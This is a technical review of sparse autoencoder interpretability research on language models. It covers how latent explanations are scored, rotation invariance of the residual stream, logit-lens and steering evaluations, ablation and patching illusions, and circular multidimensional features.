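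A score of 0.84 is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule can do better without reading the explanation. Chen did not find that the language models were using this shortcut, and removing it left the score of the one model tested about the same. Nor did Chen show that published rankings of latents are wrong. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score of such a rule, and checking that the score drops when the explanations are shuffled. The explanations did contain real information, though much less than the headline scores suggest. In a simulation test on passages cut at random positions, one scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the true activations when it saw the right explanation, and of 0.01 when it saw one for a different latent.

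Even an accurate description doesn't show that training found a meaningful direction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs in which some weights stay frozen at random values. The partly frozen SAEs scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and some of their latents appeared to represent abstract concepts. This fits the finding that random directions in BERT have top examples with clear themes.

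Randomising the language model instead of the SAE gives less consistent results. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on their transformer after shuffling its weights. They found that many latents responded to a single token, and they could make little sense of the rest. But Chen notes that a later study by Heap and colleagues found that SAEs for random transformers score nearly as well as those for trained ones. Single-token latents may partly explain this, because a description such as "fires on the word 'file'" is accurate and easy for a scorer to apply, whether or not the network has learned anything about files.

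## How much can be learned from the weights without running any inputs?

A latent's weights, unlike the activating inputs researchers find for it, don't depend on the choice of corpus, and reading the weights takes only a few matrix multiplications. But a direction such as (0.8, 0.6) has meaning only through its relation to inputs or to other weights, such as the unembedding.

### Rotating the residual stream

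As the first section mentioned, one can rotate a transformer's residual stream without changing the model's behaviour, a point that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues made in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved a precise version of this while looking for a way to compress language models. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors but preserves their lengths and dot products. Apply Q to everything the model writes to the residual stream, meaning the token embeddings and the output of each attention and MLP layer. Then apply Q to every weight vector that reads from the stream, including the unembedding vectors. Each reading w · x stays the same, because

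(Qw) · (Qx) = w · x.

Every layer therefore computes what it did before and writes a rotated version of its old output, and the logits don't change.

For example, a quarter turn changes (a, b) into (−b, a). The toy latent from the first section had encoder weights (1, 0.5) and decoder weights (0.8, 0.6). Its encoder weights had a dot product of 2.5 with the activation (2, 1). After the turn, the encoder weights are (−0.5, 1) and the activation is (−1, 2), so the dot product is still 2.5. The decoder weights become (−0.6, 0.8), at right angles to the old ones, but the latent still activates on the same inputs and has the same effect on the output.

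The proof depends on how the model normalises the residual stream before a layer reads it. RMSNorm, a common method, divides the vector by a multiple of its length, which a rotation doesn't change. Many models then multiply each entry by a learned scale. This would interfere with the rotation, so the scales first have to be moved into the weights that read the result, as *QuaRot* (2024) does to run rotated models at low numerical precision. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of the entries. According to *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), this singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this problem by moving the subtraction into the weights that write to the stream.

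Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the argument by rotating a model with 200 million parameters, after altering its normalisation to suit the rotation. The loss, 3.02 before the rotation, changed much less than it does between training runs with different random seeds. But in a typical layer of the original model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 entries took unusually large values. They provisionally attributed this to the Adam optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. A later post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation, because a small model trained with a simpler optimizer (SGD) did not have the effect. So individual entries can have unusual statistics even though rotating the model doesn't change its function.

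Neurons are different, because their nonlinearity acts on each one separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) shows that the only invertible linear changes one can make before a ReLU and undo after it are reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number. *Relative Representations* (2024) notes a similar restriction for GELU and sigmoid, two other common nonlinearities.

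Godfrey and colleagues also looked for a practical consequence in image models by counting the units that matched visual concepts people can name. Rotating the axes lowered the count in a standard ResNet-50, where a ReLU follows each block, but not in a version without that ReLU. The architecture therefore gives the individual neurons in an MLP a special status that the entries of the residual stream lack.

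### Which claims survive a change of coordinates

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) goes beyond rotations and argues that a claim about a direction is incomplete until it specifies which changes of coordinates only redescribe the same thing. Mathematicians call such a set of changes a group, and the rule for how each object changes under them a group action.

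Suppose every activation h becomes Ah + t, where A is an invertible matrix and t is a fixed shift. A vector v added to activations, such as a latent's decoder weights, becomes Av. A vector w used to read activations, such as encoder weights or a linear probe, must become A⁻ᵀw (the inverse transpose of A times w) to give the same readings, with the bias adjusted to cancel the effect of t. The dot product of v and w is unchanged.

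The two rules are the same for a rotation but differ for other changes. If A doubles the first entry, the decoder weights (0.8, 0.6) become (1.6, 0.6), while the encoder weights (1, 0.5) become (0.5, 0.5). Their dot product stays 1.1, but their cosine falls from 0.98 to 0.91.

A filter w follows one of these rules and a pattern follows the other, so no formula that uses only the filter can convert it into a pattern for every A. The formula of Haufe and colleagues works because it also uses the covariance matrix Σ of the activations. Under the same change, Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, so Σw becomes AΣw, as a pattern should. But computing Σ requires running inputs, so the weights of a probe are not enough to find the pattern.

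Yao and colleagues list which quantities survive which changes:

| Permitted changes | What survives |
|---|---|
| Any invertible A, with any shift | The number of dimensions that centred activations span; whether one subspace contains another |
| Rotation, uniform scaling and shift | Also the cosine between two directions, and the leading principal components |
| Rotation and shift | Also lengths, distances, the size of an intervention and an SAE's reconstruction error |

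A claim about what a model computes must stay true under any change to the weights that leaves the computation the same. Ashkboos and colleagues showed that the residual stream can be rotated without changing the computation, if the weights are adjusted to match. Their result doesn't cover stretches, which would change the length that normalisation divides by. Rotations preserve angles, so cosines between residual-stream directions, including those between encoder and decoder weights, meet this requirement.

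Cosines between vectors inside an attention head can change even when the model's outputs don't. For each token position, a head computes a query vector and a key vector, and the dot product of one position's query with another's key determines how much the first position attends to the second. In the basic version of attention, doubling the first entry of every query and halving the first entry of every key leaves all these dot products unchanged, but it changes the cosine between two keys. Yao and colleagues show that such changes are more limited, but still possible, with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which many current models use. They criticise explanations of KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity. Two sets of weights that define the same model could lead KeyDiff to discard the keys of different tokens.

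The choice also affects SAEs. If we stretched the activations along one axis and adjusted an existing SAE to match, its latents would keep the same values. But mistakes along that axis would add more to the reconstruction error, so a newly trained SAE could learn different directions.

Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact whether or not other weights would compute the same function. But they say that anyone who draws a more general conclusion from this geometry has to show that it stays the same across training runs.

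### The logit lens and its counterpart

Dot products between vectors that write to the residual stream and vectors that read from it survive rotation, so they are the natural place to look for meaning. Elhage and colleagues called the products of one layer's output weights with a later layer's input weights "virtual weights", because they act as direct connections between the two layers. Liu and Deng apply the same idea to SAE latents. For a latent with encoder weights e and decoder weights d, they compute two scores for every token in the vocabulary:

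input score = e · (token embedding)

output score = norm(d) · (unembedding vector),

where norm is the model's final normalisation. Tokens with high input scores should activate the latent, and tokens with high output scores should become more likely when it is active. Researchers call the second calculation the logit lens.

The results can be easy to interpret. For one latent in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, the ten tokens with the highest output scores include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". For another, they are words for "your" in several languages.

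Liu and Deng counted such latents using three criteria: the top ten tokens had to be similar in spelling, they had to have similar embeddings, and the scores had to be concentrated on a few tokens. For the output scores, an average of 24% of latents per layer passed all three in Gemma-2-2B, 26% in Gemma-2-9B and 21% in Llama-3.1-8B. These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set at the median values for one layer about two thirds of the way through each model. Cutoffs at the 25th percentile would raise the Gemma figures to about 50%, and cutoffs at the 75th would lower them to 10%. Shared spelling also helps a latent pass, so one for tokens that begin with "ex" did.

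The pattern across layers is more robust. In Llama, almost no early latents had coherent output tokens, but more than half of those in the last layer did. Coherent input tokens were very common in the first few layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. So early latents mostly detect input tokens, and many late ones promote output tokens. This agrees with Chris Olah's suggestion, in a July 2025 update from Anthropic, that token embeddings approximate the features of very early layers, while unembedding vectors approximate very late features that make the model output a particular token.

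In the Gemma models, both kinds of score were coherent most often in the early and late layers and least often in the middle. The two scores tend to agree because Gemma uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, and its latents' encoder and decoder weights are fairly well aligned. This makes the early layers ambiguous, because a latent whose decoder weights only represent that the current word is "ice" would also appear to promote "ice" as the next word.

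### Testing the output scores

To check the criteria, Liu and Deng gave another language model the top five tokens for each latent in a large sample and asked whether the tokens had one coherent meaning. Its answers agreed closely with the criteria (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The test was fairly easy because the sample contained only latents that passed all three criteria or failed all three.

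A coherent list of tokens might not reflect what the model does, so they also ablated latents. They sampled up to 100 passing latents in each of eight layers of Gemma-2-9B and eight of Llama-3.1-8B. For each latent, they took the text that activated it most strongly, cut it off at the point of highest activation, set the latent to zero and measured the change in the logit of its top output token. They did the same with a control latent that failed all three criteria, was active at the same position and had decoder weights with nearly the same norm.

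The median change in the logit ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across layers for the passing latents and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. The passing latent had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs. This is good evidence that the output scores identify tokens that the latent affects, at least on the text that activates it most. However, the measure doesn't include the sign of the change, so it doesn't establish that the latent raised the logit.

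The size of the gap is harder to interpret. A latent adds its decoder weights multiplied by its activation to the residual stream, but the matching covered only the decoder weights. Each passing latent was at its peak activation, while its control only had to be active. The controls also had much less effect on the model's predictions overall, which would make sense if they were adding less to the residual stream.

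Ablation can't test the input scores, as Liu and Deng acknowledge. Setting a latent to zero removes its output, but the input scores are predictions about what activates it. Testing those predictions requires running inputs and observing the latent's activation.

The output scores are also limited to the direct path from a latent to the unembedding, but later layers may read the latent's direction and compute something else from it. A latent in the middle of a model has many layers after it, so an incoherent token list is weak evidence that it has no clear function.

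Normalisation makes the scores approximate too. A running model divides by the length of the whole residual stream, whereas the logit lens divides by the length of the decoder weights alone. With RMSNorm, this difference scales all of a latent's output scores by the same factor, so it doesn't change the order of the tokens. But it changes how concentrated the scores appear, which was one of the three criteria.

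### What attention reads

A latent with no coherent tokens may still control where the model looks for information. Liu and Deng therefore multiplied each latent's normalised decoder weights by the query and key weights of the next layer's attention heads. If q_i is the query vector that latent i produces and k_j is the key vector that latent j produces, their attention score is

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_head,

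where d_head is the number of entries in each vector. This score is a dot product between a query and a key, so it survives the changes of coordinates that make cosines between keys unreliable.

A latent counted as a query specialist if, in at least one head, ten keys would receive more than 95% of its attention. In Gemma-2-9B, 54% of latents were specialists, compared with 10% in Llama. The number of specialists in Gemma rose and fell every two layers, which matches the model's alternation between attention to nearby text and attention to the full context. Llama doesn't alternate this way and didn't show the pattern. In 93–100% of pairs, ablating a specialist changed the attention pattern more than ablating its matched control.

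The percentages are artificial because all of the SAE's latents compete for attention at once, 16,384 in Gemma-2-9B and 32,768 in Llama, although only a small fraction would be active in a real text. Llama's lower figure may be partly due to its larger number of latents. Both models also use RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions. The formula for s_ij omits this rotation, so strictly it describes a token attending to its own position.

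Even so, the results suggest that latents shouldn't be dismissed just because their token lists make no sense. In most layers of the Gemma models, latents without coherent output tokens tended to have higher attention scores than latents with coherent output tokens. In Llama's early layers, the latents that recognised input tokens could have the higher scores.

### From directions to descriptions

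The logit lens produces a list of tokens, which someone still has to interpret. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, use a language model to do this. Their VocabProj method gives it the tokens with the highest output scores instead of texts that activate the feature. A second method, TokenChange, amplifies the feature while the model being studied runs and records which tokens become more likely. It therefore includes effects that pass through later layers, but it no longer relies on weights alone. They also combine these methods with ordinary descriptions based on activating texts, which can miss how a feature affects the output. Liu and Deng report that Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tried input scores but dropped them because the resulting descriptions performed worse.

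Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, dispense with the token list and train a language model to describe directions in its own activation space. They give the model a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation and add a latent's decoder direction to the activations at several positions in the prompt:

h′ = h + α n v.

Here v is the decoder direction, n is the average length of the activations at those positions, and α is a constant, usually 0.2. Training changes only the layers after this point, so the space in which the directions were defined stays the same. The training data consist of up to 48,000 latents with descriptions from Neuronpedia.

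Another language model judged whether the verbalizer's descriptions of unseen latents agreed with those on Neuronpedia. For the best version, based on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the descriptions agreed for 52% of latents that met the quality standard for the training data and 56% of those that met a stricter one. Before training, the same model's descriptions agreed for only 1–3%. Decoder directions therefore contain information about what activates a latent, and a model can learn to describe it.

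The verbalizer did better in early layers than in late ones. With 12,000 training examples, agreement for the 27-billion-parameter model was 48% at layer 16 and 25% at layer 53. Meng and colleagues suggest that early directions do better because more layers remain to process them, though each layer also had a different SAE. The logit lens shows the opposite pattern in Llama, with output tokens clearest near the last layers.

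The verbalizer also illustrates why a direction must be interpreted relative to a particular activation space. It worked on a second SAE for the same model and layer without further training, because both SAEs' directions lie in the same space. For latents from smaller Gemma models, Meng and colleagues first had to learn a map Wx + b between each smaller model's activations and the larger model's by running the same text through both. They applied only W to the decoder directions, because b cancels when one activation is subtracted from another. With this map, the large verbalizer did slightly better on latents from the 1-billion-parameter model than a verbalizer trained specifically for them, but worse on latents from the 4-billion-parameter model.

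The agreement scores measure how well the verbalizer predicts Neuronpedia's descriptions, which come from the texts that activate each latent most strongly. If those descriptions share an error, the verbalizer could reproduce it and the test would count that as a success. The verbalizer can be more precise than Neuronpedia's descriptions. For a latent that Neuronpedia describes as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", it answered "forever", the word that consistently activates the latent most. But this was one of a few selected examples. The test sets also leave out latents whose activating texts have no clear pattern.

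A description based on decoder weights can't include exceptions that exist only in the encoder weights. In the earlier absorption example, the general latent's decoder weights, P, suggest that it detects every word that starts with S. Its encoder weights, P − C, contain the exception for "short", but a reader has to know what C stands for to recognise it.

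## Do the activating inputs predict what a feature does to the output?

The inputs that activate a latent don't reliably predict its effect on the output, which depends on its decoder weights and on what later layers compute from them. Researchers measure this effect by changing the latent's value while the model runs and observing how the output changes.

The inputs and the effect agree in the best-known example, from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). One latent in their largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet activates most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in images. When they clamped this latent (held it at a fixed value whatever the input) at 10 times its highest normal activation, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Clamping a latent for transit infrastructure at 5 times its maximum made the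 model mention a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have. Templeton and colleagues had interpreted both latents only from inputs that activate them, and they intervened on prompts that don't, so the agreement wasn't guaranteed.

A latent for errors in computer code gives more detailed evidence. It activates on mistakes such as misspelt variable names and division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in ordinary English. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the latent to a high value on correct code, the model made up an error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the result the code would have given without the fault. With a slightly different prompt, the model also rewrote the code correctly, though this depended on the details of the prompt.

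These examples show that activating inputs can predict an effect, but not how often they do. Templeton and colleagues chose the bridge and transit latents because they were easy to interpret. The clamped values are also far outside the latents' normal range, and a ReLU latent never takes a negative value unless it is clamped.

### Input features and output features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured how often a latent promotes the same tokens that activate it. They distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the input, from output features, which mainly influence the tokens the model generates. Both of their scores start from L, the 20 tokens ranked highest by a latent's logit lens.

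The input score uses up to 100 texts that strongly activate the latent. It is the share of these texts in which the token with the highest activation belongs to L. The output score comes from running the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", while raising the latent by 10 times the highest activation of any latent on that prompt. (Liu and Deng's score of the same name, in the previous section, uses only the weights.) For the token in L that the model then ranks highest, Arad and colleagues compute

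P = (1 − r/|V|) p,

where r is the token's rank, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the intervention minus P without it. For any likely token r/|V| is close to zero, so the score is roughly an increase in probability.

A latent in layer 8 of one model had an input score of 0.82 because it activates on the word "primary", but its output score was only 0.000005. Steering with it at moderate strength had no clear effect. At high strength the model repeated the word "school", which often follows "primary", so the activating inputs partly predicted the effect. They identify the word that the latent represents, and the later layers predict what comes after that word. A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair.

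Arad and colleagues scored 100 latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Latents in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the opposite pattern. Latents in between tended to score low on both. Few latents scored high on both, and those that did often promoted a word that goes with the activating one. For example, a latent for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

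Arad and colleagues found that latents seldom promote the tokens that activate them, which is a narrower result than finding no relation between inputs and effects. A latent can have a low input score even when its activating inputs have a clear meaning. For example, a latent that activates on "Eiffel" and promotes "Paris" would have an input score of zero, although people could easily guess its effect from its inputs.

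Choosing latents by output score improved steering. Without selection, the generated texts averaged 0.5–0.6 tokens from L. With only latents scoring at least 0.9, the average rose to 1.1–1.4, while choosing the same number of latents at random made no significant difference. Some of this improvement follows from the definitions, because the output score and the measure of success both depend on tokens from L.

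### SAE latents against simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a more independent test. It takes 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, from Neuronpedia's descriptions of SAE latents. It tests how well each method detects a concept in a text and how well each method steers the model to include that concept in its answers. To score steering, another language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. The final score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

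The detection score below is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above a text without it. Both scores are averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
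| SAE latent that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The two SAE rows bear directly on whether a latent's activating inputs predict its effect on the output. When Wu and colleagues replaced each latent with the one that best detected the concept in labelled examples, detection improved greatly but steering didn't improve. The detection test was fairly easy, though, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

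The linear probe and the difference of means were equally good at detection, but the difference of means was more than twice as good at steering. This is expected if the probe is a filter and the difference of means is a pattern. A single direction can do both fairly well if training rewards both, as in ReFT-r1.

Arad and colleagues reran the SAE test on the two Gemma-2-9B layers and kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. The steering scores rose to 0.546 and 0.470, roughly three times the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported. Without selection, the rerun scored 0.293 and 0.387, also above the earlier results, so the selection itself improved the scores by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. Each concept is paired with one latent, so the selection also removed concepts, whereas the published scores of the other methods cover all of them. The selected latents came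 close to ReFT-r1 in one layer and scored higher in the other, but prompting still scored above 1.07 in both.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched each tag to latents active in a large share of the posts with that tag. On several websites, steering with the best matches scored about as well as the published result for LoRA, but below prompting. They also discarded latents with very low output scores, but leaving out this step made only a modest difference.

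This result suggests that activating inputs can predict a feature's effect on the output quite well if the labels are good. It doesn't contradict the failure of the best-detecting latents in *AxBench*, because Wu and colleagues had to find a latent for every concept, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches. Their topics also seem to have been easier, since prompting scored higher too.

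A concept may also be spread over several latents. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) studied methods that rank latents by how differently they activate on desired and undesired outputs, then steer with the top few hundred. Adding more latents often stopped helping or made steering worse. In one test, they kept the top 50 latents and added 50 drawn at random from the next 100, repeating the draw 32 times. Some of these sets outperformed the top 100 latents, though with 32 attempts a few may have done so by luck.

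Liu and colleagues then replaced some of the top latents with others whose decoder directions were similar to those of the highest-ranked latents. This raised the success rate in all 24 combinations of model, method and task they tested, but the median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points. The activation statistics were therefore a useful guide to steering, though not the best available.

### One direction, many effects

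Even if a latent always represents the same thing, removing it can have different effects in different contexts. Suppose latent j has the value z_j and decoder weights d_j. Ablating it changes the SAE's reconstruction by

−z_j d_j.

This change always has the same direction, and only its length depends on the input. But the later layers combine it nonlinearly with the rest of the activation and with information from other tokens.

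A toy example shows that ablating the same latent can have completely different effects in different contexts. Let the activation have two entries, x1 and x2, where x1 = 1 is the latent's contribution and x2 comes from the context. One neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and adds its value to the logit for "apple". Another computes ReLU(x1 − x2) and adds its value to the logit for "car". Ablating the latent sets x1 to 0, which changes the activation by (−1, 0) whatever x2 is. If x2 is 1, this lowers the "apple" logit by 1 and leaves the "car" logit unchanged. If x2 is 0, it lowers the "car" logit by 1 and leaves the "apple" logit unchanged, so the two effects on the logits are at right angles.

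Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how common this is in Gemma-2-2B. They used three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 latents, trained on the residual stream after layer 12. For a latent that is active in context c, they define the removal effect as

Δ_c = logits_c(x̂ − z_j d_j) − logits_c(x̂),

where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. Comparing two reconstructions, instead of comparing one with the original activation, keeps the SAE's reconstruction error out of the result. They calculated this effect in up to 64 contexts per latent. If the effects point in nearly the same direction, the average cosine between pairs of them is close to 1. They also looked for other patterns, such as effects that vary within a few dimensions.

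Hoang and colleagues expected the pattern to depend on what a latent does. They call a latent value-like if it is tied to fixed information, such as the country a city belongs to, and pointer-like if it supports an operation on whatever is in the context, such as copying a word that appeared earlier.

To find pointer-like latents, they used four tasks: continuing a repeated sequence of random words, giving the label that a prompt attaches to certain words, applying rules about invented categories, and translating words after a few examples. For each task, they selected latents that were active just before the answer in at least 90% of the examples and that met a similar requirement within groups of related prompts. Ablating all the latents selected for a task lowered accuracy more than ablating other latents that activated about as often and as strongly. The largest contrast for TopK SAEs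 was on the labelling task, where ablating nine selected latents reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, compared with an average of 93.6% when control latents were ablated.

The selected latents clearly mattered, but only 3 of 239 had a single consistent output direction. Another 3 had effects within a few dimensions, 74 had diffuse effects, and 159 fitted none of these categories. The total adds up the results for each task and SAE, so it counts a latent more than once if several tasks share it. It also includes 57 latents from translation, a task that Hoang and colleagues consider a mixture of the two types because it also relies on stored vocabulary.

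For value-like latents, they used questions about which country a city is in, and a search procedure that selects latents whose values can change the model's answer. Only latents with measurable effects in at least eight contexts had enough data to classify:

| SAE type | Enough data | One consistent direction | A few dimensions | Diffuse | No category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 1,860 | 4,760 |
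| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 277 | 441 |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 452 | 759 |

The few remaining latents had effects that pointed both ways along one line or fell into several clusters.

Value-like latents were no more likely than pointer-like ones to have effects in a single consistent direction (at most 1.2% for any type of SAE, compared with 1.3%). But 14–36% of value-like latents had effects within a few dimensions, compared with about 1% of pointer-like latents. The design of the tasks probably explains part of this difference. The correct answer in the copying task changes with every set of random words, so a latent that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to affect different logits.

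The consistency measure is also strict, because it uses the whole vocabulary. Suppose a latent always lowers the logit for "France" by 1 and also changes other logits by a vector of length 2, which points in a different direction each time. If these vectors are at right angles to one another, the average cosine between removal effects is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. By this measure the latent has no single direction, even though a researcher interested only in "France" would consider it perfectly reliable.

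Hoang and colleagues list further limits. They tested one model at one layer, with structured prompts instead of ordinary text. More than half of the latents they selected either had too little data or fitted no category, and the percentages for the rest may not apply to those latents. Effects that look diffuse in the logits may be simpler a few layers earlier.

Their results are compatible with the Golden Gate example because removing a latent at its normal strength is very different from clamping it at 10 times its maximum. The toy latent from the first section, with decoder weights (0.8, 0.6), has a value of 1.5 on the activation (2, 1) and is off on (−1, 2), which is at right angles to the first. Clamping the latent at 15 turns these activations into (12.8, 9.1) and (11, 11), which have a cosine of 0.99. Once a layer normalises their lengths, the two vectors are almost the same. Extreme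 clamping can therefore make an effect look more consistent across contexts than it is at normal strengths. This may also be why very strong steering tends to make a model repeat a single word.

### An effect through an unused pathway

Intervening on a direction can produce exactly the expected effect even if the network doesn't use that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrated this for activation patching, in which researchers run a model on one input but replace part of an activation with its value from another input. Patching along a direction replaces only the activation's component in that direction. If the output changes to match the other input, that doesn't establish that the direction carries the relevant feature.

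Their toy network takes a number x, computes the activation (x, 0, x) and multiplies it by output weights (0, 2, 1), so its output is also x. Only the third entry carries x to the output. The first varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero. The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 doesn't involve the third entry. Suppose we patch along v from x = 3 into x = 1. The activations are (3, 0, 3) and (1, 0, 1), and their dot products with v differ by 2/√2. The patch therefore adds (2/√2) v = (1, 1, 0) to the second activation, which becomes (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

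The patch works perfectly, although the original network never uses the second entry. The disconnected first entry provides the difference between the two inputs, and the dormant second entry produces the effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small. After "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John", based partly on the order in which the names first appear. They trained a direction in one MLP layer so that patching along it would make the model behave as if the order were different. This reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer strengthened it by 8% on average. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the reduction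 fell to 13.5%. If the direction carried the information that the model uses, removing that part should have made little difference.

MLP layers are vulnerable to this because their activations have many disconnected directions, which don't affect the layer's output. In this model, the output weights map 3,072 entries to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions are disconnected. In the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues found a direction that passed the same check. Its effect was 140.7%, and still 127.5% after they removed the disconnected part.

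Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, warn more generally about directions that have a greater effect than the whole activation. They prove that if we split an activation into parts at right angles, the effects of patching the parts add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole. In the toy network, which is linear, the sum is exact. The parts along v, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and the third entry have effects of 2, −2 and 2, which add up to the total change in the output, 2. One part can have a greater effect than the whole only if the other parts together change the output in the opposite direction.

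Training a direction to have the largest possible effect favours such parts. In an existing benchmark, directions trained this way scored a median of two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. By this standard, even the effect of the successful residual-stream direction in GPT-2 Small is somewhat inflated, because patching the whole residual stream had an effect of 123.6%. SAE training doesn't reward effects on the output, so it avoids this bias, but choosing latents for their large effects could bring it back.

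Researchers dispute whether the GPT-2 direction is an illusion. The same calculations would fit an MLP layer that represents the order of the names twice, along two directions whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because it would have to happen in many layers. They concede that rotating the toy network's three entries would make v the direction that carries the information, so in that network the difference between used and unused directions depends on the choice of coordinates. In a real transformer, the equivalent rotation would have to mix MLP activations with residual stream activations, which belong to separate parts of the network.

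### Removing a latent and adding one

Ablation and clamping test different things. Ablating a latent where it is active tests whether the model uses the latent's contribution in that context. This can reveal effects that the activating inputs don't suggest. For example, latent 1085 activates on "short", and only ablation showed that it also supplies the word's first letter for spelling. A lack of effect is harder to interpret, because the same information may exist elsewhere in the model and some components become active only when another one fails.

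Clamping a latent where it is normally off tests whether the model can respond to its direction. The Golden Gate experiment showed that later layers can turn the bridge latent's direction into text about the bridge. To learn whether those layers rely on that direction when the model reads ordinary sentences about the bridge, researchers would have to ablate the latent on those sentences and compare the effect with that of ablating other active latents.

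A successful intervention also doesn't identify a unique direction. Braun studied steering vectors, computed as differences of mean activations, for 36 types of behaviour in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Vectors computed for the same behaviour from seven kinds of prompt pointed in distinct directions but worked about equally well. In earlier work on such vectors, the average effect was often positive, but on some inputs steering had no effect or the opposite of the intended one. Braun found that a vector was more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of activations pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector.

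## Can one meaning need more than one direction?

Some variables don't fit along a single direction. The days of the week form a cycle, so Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday, and no arrangement along a line preserves this. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models arrange the seven days in order around a circle, and the twelve months around another. A circle lies in a plane, and describing a position in a plane takes two directions.

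### Irreducible features

Any two features span a plane, so a definition of two-dimensional features has to exclude planes that merely hold two separate ones. Engels and colleagues call a two-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift gives it coordinates a and b that meet either of these conditions:

- a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
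- a and b are never active at the same time. Their example is a set of dog breeds, each with its own direction.

If no rotation and shift achieves this, the feature is irreducible. The days of the week fail the first condition because independent coordinates would put the seven points on a rectangular grid, and seven points on a circle can't form one.

Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues replaced the two conditions with scores. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between a and b under any rotation (mutual information measures how much knowing one variable helps predict another). The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a straight line. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index. For seven exact points on a circle, a line through any two contains 2/7 of the data, so the mixture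 index is about 0.29. For two equally common features that never occur together, the index is at least 0.5, because a line along either axis contains half the data.

### Finding the circles

Two latents could span the plane of a circle, but both would have to be active for most days of the week. The sparsity penalty instead favours many latents, each pointing towards a different part of the circle. Neighbouring latents then have similar decoder weights. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped latents by the cosine between their decoder weights, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and examined the directions in which the reconstructions varied most.

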